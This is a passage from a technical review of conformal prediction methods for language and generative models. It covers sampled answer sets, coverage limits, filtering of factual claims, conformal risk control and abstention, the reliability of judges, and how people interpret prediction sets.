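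The guarantee is that a set contains an answer this judge accepts, even if that answer is wrong. If 90% of sets contain an accepted answer, but in 5% of cases the judge accepts only wrong answers, actual coverage is 85%. A judge that is too strict does not cause this shortfall. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) prove in *Conformal Language Modeling* that actual coverage is at least as high as promised if the judge used for calibration never accepts a bad answer.

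### Conformal language modeling

Quach's group built the first widely used method for free text. It makes a set in four steps:

1. Sample an answer from the language model.
2. Discard it if its estimated quality is too low or if it is too similar to an answer already in the set.
3. Otherwise, add it to the set.
4. Stop if confidence in the set is high enough or the sampling budget has run out. If not, return to step 1.

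The quality estimate is the probability the model gives the answer, adjusted for length. Similarity is how much wording two answers share. Confidence in the set can be the quality of its best answer, the sum of its answers' qualities, or the number of samples so far.

If every sample were independently acceptable with a known probability p, the stopping rule would need no calibration. The number of samples required for an error level α would be

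k = ⌈log α / log(1 − p)⌉,

which is seven for p = 0.3 and α = 0.1. But p is unknown and differs between questions, so the method has to calibrate its three thresholds, for quality, similarity and confidence.

With three thresholds, there is no single score to rank. Quach and colleagues therefore use Learn Then Test, a 2021 method that tests, for each combination of thresholds, the hypothesis that it fails on more than a share α of prompts. The p-value is the probability that a combination with a failure rate of exactly α would fail on as few calibration prompts as this one did, or fewer. With 100 prompts and α = 0.1, the p-value is 2.4% for four failures and 5.8% for five, so a combination passes at the 5% level only if it fails on four prompts or fewer.

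If a user tested hundreds of combinations in this way, some bad ones would pass by luck. The method prevents this by splitting the calibration data. It uses one part to rank promising combinations and the other to test them in that order, stopping at the first that doesn't pass. Among those that pass, it picks the one with the best balance of small sets and few wasted samples.

The guarantee is stricter than ordinary marginal coverage. For at least 95% of calibration sets, the method returns an acceptable answer for at least 1 − α of new prompts. If no combination passes, it returns nothing. The prompts must be independent draws from one source, so they can't be successive turns of a conversation.

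The 2023 experiments allowed up to 20 samples per prompt and covered three tasks:

| Task | Model | What counted as acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on chest X-rays | An image encoder with GPT-2 small | Software finds the same 14 labels as in a radiologist's report |
| News summaries | T5-XL | Enough shared wording with a human summary |
| Trivia questions | LLaMA-13B | Exact match with a reference answer |

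Over 100 trials, the average failure rate never exceeded the target. On the trivia questions, stopping rules based on the model's probabilities gave sets less than half as large as those from a rule that only counted samples. On the longer texts, the two kinds of rule gave sets of similar size. These models are obsolete, but the procedure became the standard comparison for later methods. The X-ray results also depend heavily on the judge, since two reports can agree on all 14 labels and still differ on something else that matters to the patient.

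### The limit of finite sampling

If each sample is right with probability 0.3, ten independent samples all miss about 2.8% of the time, because 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028. This assumes that every question is equally hard. Suppose instead that the model never answers a tenth of the questions correctly and answers the others correctly a third of the time. A random sample is still right with probability 0.3, but ten samples all miss on 11.6% of questions. More sampling cannot lower this below 10%, so coverage cannot exceed 90%.

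Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression*, found that GPT-4o-mini produced a correct answer within 25 samples on about 85% of the problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. That is the upper limit on coverage for sets drawn from those samples, and conformal language modeling did not reach it. The method yielded no valid thresholds for error levels below 20%, partly because its filters sometimes discarded correct answers.

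Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, estimate the limit before choosing a target. They draw K samples for each of n calibration questions and compute the minimum achievable risk,

(number of questions for which all K samples are wrong) / (n + 1).

If 100 out of 1,000 questions have no correct sample, the minimum achievable risk is about 10%. For a target risk α above this minimum, the method gives each sample a confidence score and keeps those that reach a cutoff. The score is higher when the model is more certain of an answer and when other samples have the same meaning. The cutoff is the strictest one for which (misses + 1)/(n + 1) is at most α. This guarantees marginal coverage of at least 1 − α if α is at least the minimum achievable risk.

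The team tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B, on six collections of general, scientific, medical and financial questions. With 20 samples per question, coverage stayed close to or above the target when the target was feasible, and usually fell short when it wasn't. Drawing more samples lowered the minimum risk, but with diminishing returns. Stricter targets produced larger sets, and merging answers that meant nearly the same thing made the sets smaller.

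Two weaknesses remain. By default, the judge accepted any answer whose text was similar enough to the reference, but two nearly identical sentences can differ in a date or a dose. The minimum risk is also only an estimate, so an impossible error level can look feasible. Suppose the user wants an error level of 10%, but the samples are all wrong for 11% of questions. With 100 calibration questions, about a third of calibration sets would contain few enough failures to make 10% look feasible. With 2,000 questions, as in the experiments, about 7% would.

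### Predicting how many samples a question needs

A user can avoid the limit by allowing the method to return "any answer" for some questions. This set contains every possible answer, so it always includes a correct one, but it is useless. The aim is then to return it as rarely as possible.

Shahrokhi and colleagues do this by predicting how many samples each question needs. For every calibration question, they count the samples up to and including the first acceptable one, and record 26 if none of the first 25 is acceptable. A small auxiliary model estimates from the prompt alone how likely one sample is to be acceptable, and the formula for k above converts that probability into a predicted count. The nonconformity score is the amount by which the recorded count exceeds the prediction, or zero if it does not. Split conformal calibration then adds the same correction to every prediction.

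Suppose the correction is four. If a new question has an estimated success probability of 0.3, the predicted number of samples is seven, so the method draws 11 and returns all the distinct answers. If the estimate is 0.08, the prediction alone is 28, which exceeds the budget of 25, so the method returns "any answer".

The guarantee is ordinary marginal coverage, with "any answer" counted as correct. For GPT-4o-mini on MATH, only 85% of problems have a correct sample, so a 90% target requires "any answer" for at least 5% of problems. The actual share was probably much higher because the auxiliary model can't identify exactly which problems have no correct sample. With a target of about 90%, the better version of the method produced a finite set containing a correct answer for at least 45% of questions on MATH, on the simpler arithmetic problems of GSM8K and on trivia questions. Its auxiliary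 model used the internal activity of Phi-2, a small open model, as input because that of GPT-4o-mini is not public. On MBPP, a benchmark of short programs, this version had only 150 training examples and did less well.

### Estimating the probability of unseen answers

Samples can also show how much the user has not yet seen. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, measure this with the missing mass, the total probability of all answers that have not yet appeared. They estimate it with the same Good–Turing idea that Xie and colleagues applied to new faces, but from repeated samples for one question:

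missing mass ≈ (answers that appeared exactly once) / (number of samples).

They also estimate that one more sample would reduce it by 2N₂/t², where N₂ is the number of answers that appeared exactly twice and t is the number of samples.

Suppose ten samples for the capital of Australia give "Canberra" five times, "Sydney" twice, and "Melbourne", "Perth" and "Hobart" once each. The estimated missing mass is 3/10, and one more sample should reduce it by about 2/100. The method keeps sampling while the expected reduction is above a threshold, which the user sets to stay within an average budget.

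The prediction set may include the label "everything else", which stands for all answers not sampled. A sampled answer's score is 1 minus its estimated probability, while the score for "everything else" is 2 minus the missing mass, or 1.7 in the example. So "everything else" enters the set only after all the sampled answers, and it enters sooner for questions with a larger missing mass. The method guarantees marginal coverage at any target, with "everything else" counted as a hit.

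The experiments used 250 to 300 questions per task, half of them for calibration, with Llama 3 8B for shapes and dates and Mixtral 8x7B for GSM8K. To compare their method with conformal language modeling and a later variant, SCOPE-Gen, the researchers added the label to both. The table shows how often each method returned it:

| Task and target | Conformal language modeling | SCOPE-Gen | Missing mass |
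|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric shapes, 60% | 40% | 38% | 7% |
| GSM8K, 95% | 70% | 61% | 16% |
| Dates, 70% | 32% | 51% | 25% |

On GSM8K, the new method gave about 79% of questions a set that contained the correct answer but not the label "everything else", compared with 23% for conformal language modeling. This comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the other two methods were not designed to use that label sparingly.

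The estimated missing mass can be low even when the right answer has not appeared. If the model wrongly answers "Sydney" ten times out of ten, the estimate is zero, and this question is among the last to have "everything else" added to its answer set. Calibration keeps the overall share of misses at α, but many of those misses will be on questions that the model consistently gets wrong.

### Predicting which questions the model can answer

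In *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, Azizi (2026) tested how well the missing mass identifies questions without a correct sample. A random question without a correct sample had a higher missing mass than a random question with one only 55% of the time (chance would give 50%). A detector trained on labelled examples ranked such pairs correctly 78% of the time. With a 90% coverage target, the calibration step of Noorani and colleagues returned the fallback label for 85% of questions, and coverage was 98.7%. The trained detector returned it for 46%, with coverage of 92.4%.

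The 85% is much worse than the 16% on GSM8K, but Azizi's questions ask mostly for obscure facts, and the test left out the adaptive sampling. Ties may also have contributed. With 50 samples per question, many questions have no answer that appears exactly once, so their missing mass is zero. If the cutoff falls on these questions' shared score of 2, every question receives the label.

Azizi calls a question matchable if at least one sampled answer matches the reference. The share of matchable questions is a ceiling on coverage for any set built from the samples. To measure it, Azizi had small open models restate each question in five ways, sampled ten answers to each version, and grouped answers with similar meanings. These are some of the results for a 90% target, where set size counts groups:

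| Model and questions | Matchable questions | Coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 81.1% | 81.1% | 1.82 |
| Qwen3-8B, PopQA | 53.3% | 53.3% | 1.74 |
| Qwen3-8B, SimpleQA | 36.7% | 36.7% | 1.77 |
| Ministral 3 8B, PopQA | 48.7% | 48.7% | 3.57 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, SimpleQA | 20.7% | 20.7% | 1.66 |

Coverage equals the ceiling in all five rows because the target is out of reach and the sets already contain every useful sample. Set size is not a reliable sign of this problem, since Qwen3-8B's sets were about as small on SimpleQA as on TriviaQA but lacked the reference answer more than three times as often. With the same number of samples, a larger model helped only slightly, raising the share of matchable questions from 61.1% for Qwen3-8B to 66.0% for Qwen3-32B.

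Azizi proves two guarantees. If the user calibrates only on matchable questions, coverage is at least 1 − α among matchable new questions. Nobody knows in advance which new questions are matchable, so the second guarantee uses a classifier that predicts this from the question's text before any sampling. Among questions that the classifier predicts to be matchable,

1 − α − ρ ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − ρ,

where ρ is the share of them that are not. With α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.15, coverage is between 75% and 85%. The user can estimate ρ from labelled questions and decide whether the range is acceptable.

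The classifier helped only moderately. Coverage averaged 74% on the questions it selected, compared with 65% on all questions. On PopQA, a set of questions about little-known people and things, 19 of 20 tests still fell short of the target. The second guarantee is weaker than 90% coverage, but it applies to sets of actual answers, with no fallback label that always counts as correct.

### Sampling one answer from the reliable ones

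The method in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) returns a single answer instead of a set, drawn at random from the answers that score above a calibrated cutoff. Another model rates each claim in an answer between 0 and 1, given the claims before it, and the answer's score is the product of these ratings. So that there is always something to return, the method adds a refusal that always passes the cutoff and has a fixed weight of 0.1.

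Suppose 5 of 20 sampled answers pass. Their combined weight is 0.9 × 5/20 = 0.225, so the method declines to answer with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.225), or 31%. It still declines 10% of the time if all 20 pass, and always if none do.

The method guarantees that, on average, at most a share α of responses contain a false claim. Refusals count as free of false claims, so more than a share α of the actual answers can contain one. The guarantee is exact when the method picks from a fixed number of samples per prompt, but it holds for the ideal version of the procedure only as that number grows.

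Emmenegger and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.3 70B on 682 biographies and 500 MATH problems. GPT-4o rated the claims, and GPT-5.4 supplied the labels for calibration and testing. The method met its targets on both tasks. At high targets, it left far more mathematical solutions complete than removing doubtful claims did. However, the biographies it returned were slightly less likely to be error-free, because it had met part of the target by declining to answer.

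### Trajectories, grids and images

For generators that output numbers, such as positions on a map, calibration can overcome the sampling limit. Probabilistic conformal prediction (2023) draws several possible outcomes and measures the distance from the true outcome to the nearest sample. Calibration turns these distances into a radius, and the prediction set is every point within that radius of at least one sample. If the samples are poor, the radius grows until coverage reaches the target. This approach is impossible with text, because a list of all answers close to a given sentence would be endless.

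The drawback is that the sets can become larger. Suppose a taxi can turn left or right at a junction and the two routes end 2 km apart. If every sample turns left and the taxi turns right, the radius has to be about 2 km to contain the true endpoint. When this happens often enough, the radius grows for all journeys, including those on straight roads.

Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Generative Conformal Prediction*, reduce this problem by varying the number of samples. For each input, they estimate how much coverage and area another sample would add, and they allocate samples where the trade-off is best. They fix this rule before calibration, so the guarantee of marginal coverage still holds. On taxi journeys in Porto, they drew more samples near junctions and fewer along straight roads. With an average of five samples per input, the sets covered about 37% less area than with exactly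 five samples for every input. On simulated data, the reduction was about 12%.

Image tasks can also have a true answer, such as when a model reconstructs a blurred photograph. Some conformal methods for image generators return an interval for each pixel, so "containing the truth" means that the pixel's true value lies in its interval. These intervals don't show which combinations of pixel values form a realistic picture. A prompt such as "a fox in the snow" has no true image, so a guarantee would again need a judge to decide which pictures are acceptable.

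*PHDME* (2026) gives one guarantee for the whole output. It uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to produce the state of a physical system as a grid with a number in each cell. The nonconformity score is the mean squared error between a generated grid and the true one. Calibration sets a cutoff that the error of a new grid should stay below with the chosen probability. The prediction set contains every grid whose mean squared error from the generated one is within the cutoff. A grid in this set can still be badly wrong in a small area. With 10,000 cells and a cutoff of 0.01, 100 cells could each be off by 1 if all the others were exact.

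*PHDME* calibrates by generating several grids for each true grid and treating all the errors as exchangeable. But errors for the same true grid tend to be similar, so they carry less information than the same number of errors from separate examples. With five true grids and 100 generated versions of each, for example, the formula uses a sample size of 500. If the error depended only on the true grid, coverage for a 90% target would be about 83%, because a new grid has a one-in-six chance of being harder than all five.

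## Removing doubtful claims and declining to answer

A set of sampled answers leaves the user to work out which one is right. Conformal methods can instead be used to keep a single answer from a language model and remove detail from it until it is likely to be true. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) introduced this approach, which they called conformal factuality, in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*.

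A vague answer works like a large prediction set. "Lincoln was born in Hodgenville, Kentucky" is true for only a few possible birthplaces, while "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is true for every birthplace in the state. Mohri and Hashimoto therefore treat an answer y as the set of all statements that would make it true:

E(y) = {y′ : y′ implies y}.

An answer is correct exactly when the set of possibilities it allows contains the full truth about the question, so a coverage guarantee for the set is also a correctness guarantee for the answer. Removing a claim makes the set larger. An answer with no claims allows every possibility, so it is never wrong. The set is infinite, but the method never has to list it.

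### From claims to a calibrated cutoff

A language model splits the answer into separate claims, and a scoring rule rates the confidence in each one. The best rule in the 2024 tests samples five more answers to the same question and counts how many of them contain the claim. The method drops every claim that scores below a cutoff, and a language model joins the rest into a text. Calibration chooses the cutoff:

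1. A judge, usually a person, labels every claim in n calibration answers as true or false.
2. For each answer, find the safe cutoff, which is the lowest one from which upwards every kept claim is true.
3. Sort the n safe cutoffs and take the one in position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉.
4. Apply this cutoff to every new answer.

Suppose a calibration answer has five claims with confidences of 0.95 (true), 0.90 (true), 0.70 (false), 0.60 (true) and 0.40 (false).

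| Cutoff | Claims kept | False claims kept | Share of kept claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| 0.60 | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 0.70 | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 0 | 0% |

The cutoff must exceed 0.70 to remove the false claim with that score. This also removes the true claim at 0.60.

New answers can lose even more claims, because they all share one cutoff. With 19 calibration answers and a 90% target, this shared cutoff is the 18th smallest of the calibration answers' safe cutoffs. If it is 0.92, a new answer with the same five scores keeps only the claim scored 0.95, although a cutoff of 0.71 would have been enough.

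The new answer's safe cutoff is no higher than the calibrated cutoff with probability at least 1 − α, by the usual rank argument. So on average, at least a fraction 1 − α of new answers contain no false claims.

Mohri and Hashimoto labelled GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three collections, which covered biographies, search-engine questions and MATH problems. Only about a quarter of the biographies had no false claims. Filtering raised this to about 80% but removed around half of the claims. About three-quarters of the answers to the search questions and MATH problems had no false claims. Raising that share by 15 percentage points meant removing about a quarter of the claims on the search questions and a tenth on MATH. With only 25 answers for calibration, the results varied between random splits with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

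### Controlling an average loss

Conformal factuality treats an answer with one false claim as no better than an answer with ten. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, developed a more general method that limits the average of a loss, which can be any measure of how bad an output is. Let λ be a setting that makes outputs more cautious as it increases, such as the cutoff for claims. The method requires that

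- the loss never rises as λ increases,
- the loss is never higher than some known number B,
- the most cautious setting has a loss of at most α.

If L₁(λ), …, Lₙ(λ) are the losses on the calibration examples, the method uses the smallest λ for which

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on a new example is then at most α. With 99 calibration examples, losses between 0 and 1, and α = 0.1, the calibration losses must add up to at most 9.

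If λ were chosen with the new example's loss included, the average loss over all n + 1 examples would be at most α, and by exchangeability so would the expected loss on the new example. That loss is unknown in practice, so the procedure uses the largest possible value, B, in its place. The resulting setting is at least as cautious, and more cautious settings never have a higher loss, so the expected loss is still at most α.

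The formula gives the ordinary conformal cutoff if the loss is 1 when a prediction set misses the true label and 0 otherwise. It gives conformal factuality if the loss is 1 when an answer keeps a false claim and 0 otherwise. Other losses allow partial credit. For software that marks polyps in images of the gut, Angelopoulos and colleagues used the share of polyp pixels missed as the loss. They calibrated on 1,000 images with a limit of 10% on the average loss, which came to 9.9% on the other 781 images. The guarantee would also hold if the software missed one polyp in ten completely and marked the rest perfectly.

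The share of kept claims that are false is not a suitable loss because it can rise as the cutoff gets stricter. In the table above, it falls from 40% to 25% and then rises to 33%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that with such losses, the expected loss can be almost as high as B, whatever α the user chooses. They fix this by replacing each loss with the highest value it takes at that setting or any more cautious one, so the 25% in the table becomes 33%. This restores the guarantee but can make the method too cautious if the loss rises a lot.

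*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with applying the same correction to the average loss instead of to each example. That gives a lower curve, but the accompanying rule doesn't allow for the unknown new example. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) explains why the original condition works. If the loss never rises, leaving an example out of the calibration data doesn't make the chosen setting worse for that example. The paper calls this property stability and shows that it is enough to control the risk, so other stable procedures can also have a guarantee.

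### Learned scores and adaptive guarantees

With a better score, filtering removes false claims before true ones and keeps more text at the same target. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) learned a weighted combination of four existing scores. They simulated calibration and filtering during training and adjusted the weights to keep as many claims as possible. On medical answers by GPT-3.5 Turbo with a 90% target, the average share of claims kept rose from 24% to 39%.

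Most of the text was still missing, so they also let the guarantee vary by prompt. For each prompt, their method predicts how strong a guarantee would leave about 70% of the claims, and reports that probability with the answer. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee required removing almost the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee kept nearly all of it. The reported probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and are calibrated, even within groups of prompts that the user chooses in advance, such as medical specialties.

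This is more useful than a fixed target if the user reads the number. A doctor who sees 63% knows to check the answer, but a program that ignores it passes on many more errors than it would with a 90% target.

A fixed cutoff also works better for some subjects than for others. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) adjust the cutoff to the prompt without using predefined groups. They turn each prompt into numbers, as Lin and colleagues did, and train a small neural network to predict the prompt's safe cutoff. They then divide the scores by this prediction and calibrate on separate data, which preserves the average guarantee.

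The test used 300 texts on each of eight kinds of subject, with an 80% target. These are some of the shares of texts without false claims:

| Model and subject | One cutoff | Adaptive cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, inventions | 85.6% | 81.0% |
| Mistral 7B, landmarks | 73.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B, films | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B, artworks | 65.1% | 81.2% |

Across the eight subjects, the average distance from the target fell from 3.6 points to 0.9 for Mistral and from 6.5 to 0.9 for Gemma. However, the adaptive cutoff hardly changed how much text remained. With Mistral, both methods removed about 84% of all claims and 82% of the correct ones, leaving fewer than four claims per text.

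This is largely because the scores are poor at identifying false claims. On a standard measure of this ability, the best score reached 0.36 for Mistral, compared with 0.19 for random scores and 1 for a perfect one. Length also matters, because a single false claim makes the whole text count as false. To keep 20 claims and still be 80% sure that all of them are true, each would need about a 98.9% probability of being true, if errors were independent.

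### Reasoning steps that need their premises

Filtering claims one by one can make a mathematical argument unreadable. In one solution by GPT-4, this kind of filter removed a step that calculated the slope of a line but kept the next step, which set the two slopes equal. In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) require every kept step to follow from the question, accepted facts and earlier kept steps.

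GPT-4o draws a graph showing which steps of a solution depend on which. For each possible cutoff, the method produces a candidate version of the solution by removing the doubtful steps and every step that depends on a removed one. Calibration then finds a cutoff that gives coherent, correct versions often enough. Removing the dependent steps only after ordinary calibration also works, but it overshoots the target and discards more steps than necessary.

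On MATH problems, the method reached 90% factuality under this stricter definition and kept close to 80% of the steps. This is much better than the medical results, partly because GPT-4 had fewer errors to remove. At the 90% target, 64% of the error-free outputs still contained a correct final answer, while the rest didn't solve the problem.

The steps left after filtering can help the model try again. At a 95% target, when GPT-4 completed its own filtered solutions, its error rate fell from 28% to 10% with coherent filtering, but only to 26% with ordinary filtering. At a 90% target, the rates were 11% with coherent filtering and 17% with ordinary filtering. A partial argument seems much more useful when it includes all its premises.

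With this approach, GPT-4o had difficulty drawing graphs for long solutions, and the scores were again weak at strict targets. In *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026) report that the existing scores could remove up to 60% of true claims at targets above 90%. They learn a better score by replacing the method's yes-or-no decisions with smooth approximations during training. At test time they use the exact procedure, so the guarantee still applies.

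The learned score kept up to 141% more claims than the older score on MATH and up to 61% more on FELM, a collection of questions on reasoning, maths, science and general knowledge. A 141% increase is possible only if the older score kept at most 41% of the claims, so the biggest improvement came where the older score did badly.

### Certifying the start of an argument

A simpler option is to keep only the steps before the first doubtful one. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called CROP, which uses a risk score for each step from any error detector. CROP keeps the longest opening run of steps in which no score exceeds a threshold, so it needs no graph.

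The loss is 1 if the stretch contains an error and 0 if it doesn't. Raising the threshold can only lengthen the stretch, so conformal risk control applies. CROP uses the highest threshold for which

(number of calibration solutions with an error in the kept stretch + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 199 calibration solutions and a 5% limit, at most nine may fail.

In one example, a boy with 90 trading cards loses eight and buys 14. The model correctly computed the original total and the number of water cards left, but then gave the new total as 90 + 14 = 104, without subtracting the eight lost cards. This step had a risk score of 0.473, above the threshold of 0.156, so CROP kept only the first two steps. A second attempt from those steps produced the correct total, 96, and the correct answer.

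Cheung and colleagues compared CROP with a method that keeps or rejects the whole solution, using the same risk scores and a 5% limit. CROP kept slightly more steps, with 97.2% versus 95.8% on arithmetic problems and 81.6% versus 77.9% on GSM8K word problems, though the confidence intervals for GSM8K overlapped.

An error detector that is better at separating correct steps from wrong ones doesn't always give longer stretches. A false alarm discards everything after it, so it removes much more near the start than on the last step. Cheung and colleagues therefore recommend comparing detectors by how much they keep after calibration.

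### Answers with nothing left

Conformal factuality counts an empty answer as correct, so a method could meet a 90% target by deleting nine answers in ten and leaving the rest unfiltered. The same objection applies to prediction sets that contain every label, but it is harder to dismiss here because a high factuality score looks like good performance if nobody reports how much text is left.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested this on models that receive a reference text along with the question. The reference contains what the model needs for its answer, so an empty answer is clearly a failure. They report the share of answers that are not empty and the factuality of those answers alone. The two can differ a lot from the headline figure:

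factuality of non-empty answers = (overall factuality − share empty) / (1 − share empty).

If 60% of answers are empty and overall factuality is 90%, only 75% of the non-empty answers are free of false claims. Chen and colleagues also measure whether the filtered text still contains enough correct information to answer the question. Across biographies, maths and search questions, they found that strict targets often left too little to be useful.

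The objection doesn't defeat the method in general. In Mohri and Hashimoto's tests at an 80% target, most biographies lost around half of their claims, and few lost all of them. But it does mean that a factuality figure is hard to interpret without the amount of text that survives. These are the published figures for both:

| Method and text | Target | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|
| Mohri and Hashimoto, biographies by GPT-4 | 80% | about half |
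| Cherian and colleagues, learned score, medical answers by GPT-3.5 Turbo | 90% | 39% |
| Cherian and colleagues, same with adaptive targets | 50–85% | at least 70% in most answers |
| Rubashevskii and colleagues, descriptive texts by Mistral 7B | 80% | about 16% |
| Rubin-Toles and colleagues, maths by GPT-4 | 90% | close to 80% |

The methods can't be ranked because the models and texts differ too much. All of these models are old, and a stronger model needs less filtering. GPT-5 mini solved 81% of the MATH problems in Hittesdorf and colleagues' test without a wrong step, so an 80% target would have required no filtering.

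Chen and colleagues also tested calibration answers that differ from the new ones. They calibrated on claims by GPT-4 and applied the cutoff to answers by Qwen3-4B. Factuality fell below the target at strict levels, especially on MATH. It also fell when they replaced some true claims in the new answers with plausible false ones. Adding the same share of false claims to the calibration data restored factuality but left far more answers empty. A user who switches models should therefore label calibration answers from the new model.

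Filtering could require less computation, because a small model trained to judge whether a text supports a claim worked about as well as using gpt-oss-20b, a much larger language model, to rate the claims. The paper reports a more than 100-fold reduction in computation, but its own estimates imply about 29-fold.

### Conformal abstention

If removing doubtful claims would leave little of an answer, the model can decline to answer. Conformal abstention applies the classical reject option to free text, letting the model answer only if its uncertainty is below a calibrated cutoff.

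*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the original conformal abstention method, by Yadkori and colleagues, as using conformal risk control to limit the probability that the model answers and is wrong. Refusals again count as error-free, so the share of wrong answers among the questions the model does answer can exceed that limit.

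Xu and colleagues aim to guarantee the accuracy of the answers themselves. The user chooses the share of questions the model should answer, 1 − α, so α is the share of refusals, not errors. The uncertainty cutoff is the usual conformal quantile of the uncertainties on the calibration set. The model then answers a new question with probability between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n+1).

Suppose the model gets c of the n calibration questions right, and the cutoff keeps at least a share 1 − β of correct answers. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a given answer is correct is at least

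(1 − β) / (1 − α + 1/(n+1)) × c/n.

If a model can answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, but answers only half of the questions and keeps 70% of its correct answers, its bound would be 420/500, or 84%.

The proof treats c/n as the true probability that the model is right, but c/n is only an estimate. With 100 calibration questions and a true accuracy of 60%, its standard deviation is about five percentage points. The bound is also close to the model's accuracy on the calibration questions it would have answered, which is 420 out of 500 in the example. The bound is a reasonable estimate but, unlike the result for the share of questions answered, it is not a strict guarantee for a finite sample.

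The paper's other contribution is a new measure of uncertainty. Researchers believe that language models store many facts in layers called MLP blocks. Xu and colleagues measure how strongly these layers change the model's internal representation of the question, and in what direction. They treat a weak effect as a sign that the model is guessing. On six datasets, an average of 75.0% of the answers given were correct, the best result among the methods they compared. A quarter were still wrong, so abstention based on this measure is not yet enough for uses where errors have serious consequences.

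### How claims are split and judged

These guarantees, like those for sets of sampled answers, are only as reliable as the labels in the calibration data. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled the claims themselves because they had found many errors in earlier labels by crowd workers. They also counted subjective claims as acceptable, so "a prominent historian" could stay in a biography. Rubin-Toles and colleagues point out that even whether a deduction is correct is partly a matter of opinion, since a step that is obvious to a mathematician may need justification for a student.

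Small errors by the judge add up over a long answer. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of kept claims, and these errors are independent, an answer with ten kept claims has an almost 10% chance of containing at least one wrongly accepted claim. The true factuality could then be about 80% under a 90% guarantee. A test that uses the same judge for calibration and evaluation can't detect this gap.

Automatic judges are common because human labels are expensive. In the medical tests by Cherian and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the answers and also judged whether their claims agreed with a reference answer, which a language model had often written. Rubashevskii and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge and compared its judgments with people's on 40 claims. In most disagreements, GPT-4o had marked a correct claim as false, which doesn't break the guarantee. But 40 claims are too few to rule out a 1%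 rate of the more dangerous error, marking a false claim as correct.

How claims are split mostly affects how much text survives. If "born in 1942 in Toronto" is one claim, a wrong year also removes the correct city, whereas splitting it into two claims means the city can stay. The guarantee that every kept claim is true doesn't depend on this choice, as long as the judge would evaluate the whole statement the same way as its parts.

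A guarantee about the share of true claims depends on how the software splits an answer into claims. An answer with one true and one false claim is 50% true, but it becomes 75% true if the software splits the true claim into three. Mohri and Hashimoto give a version of their guarantee for such shares, but note that it has no clear meaning without an agreed way to split text. In their experiments, tolerating some false claims preserved little additional text, so the stricter guarantee is usually the better choice.

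The language model that joins the claims that passed the filter into the final text may also add or change something. Mohri and Hashimoto's proof assumes that it doesn't. They suggest showing the separate claims next to the text so that the user can check it.

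## What people and machines do with a prediction set

A user who knows that 90% of prediction sets contain the true label still has to decide what to do with a particular set. A doctor must choose one treatment and a robot must choose one movement, but a set of three labels doesn't show which label is most likely.

### From a set to a decision

A calibrated probability is easier to act on than a prediction set. If a doctor knows that a patient has a 5% chance of melanoma, she can weigh the harm of a missed cancer against the cost of a referral. If she has only a set containing "psoriasis" and "melanoma", she has to estimate that probability herself. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways people might do so.

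Suppose a prediction set with a 90% target contains psoriasis and melanoma, and in the doctor's experience 19% of such patients have psoriasis and 1% have melanoma. If she spreads her belief evenly over the set, she puts melanoma at 50%. If she gives the set a 90% probability and divides it in proportion to her experience, she puts melanoma at 0.9 × 1/20, or 4.5%. A very cautious doctor ignores probabilities, considers the worst outcome of each action, and refers the patient at once. Prediction sets suit this last approach best, but few clinics could refer every patient.

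The second doctor is also mistaken, because the 90% is an average over many patients and may not apply to this one. Hullman and colleagues found the same error in applied papers that call ordinary conformal sets "personalized".

People also differ in when they look at the set. Some choose a label first and then check whether it is in the set. Others read the set first and consider only those labels, which saves time but makes it more harmful when the set omits the true label, because they may never think of it.

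### How often a one-label set is right

The misreading is most tempting when the set has one label, because it looks like a definite answer. Here is a made-up example with 1,000 inputs and 90% coverage:

| Labels in the set | Inputs | Sets with the true label | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 500 | 410 | 82% |
| Several | 500 | 490 | 98% |
| All sets | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

Someone who assumes that one-label sets are right 90% of the time expects 50 errors among them but gets 90. Large sets rarely leave out the true label, so most misses tend to occur in small sets. As with the reject option, the error rate among one-label sets can be as high as 20% here, which is α divided by the proportion of all sets that have one label. With more than two labels, the rate can also be lower than α if most misses fall on larger sets. A user can estimate it by counting the correct one-label sets among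 labelled examples not used for calibration.

### Experiments with people

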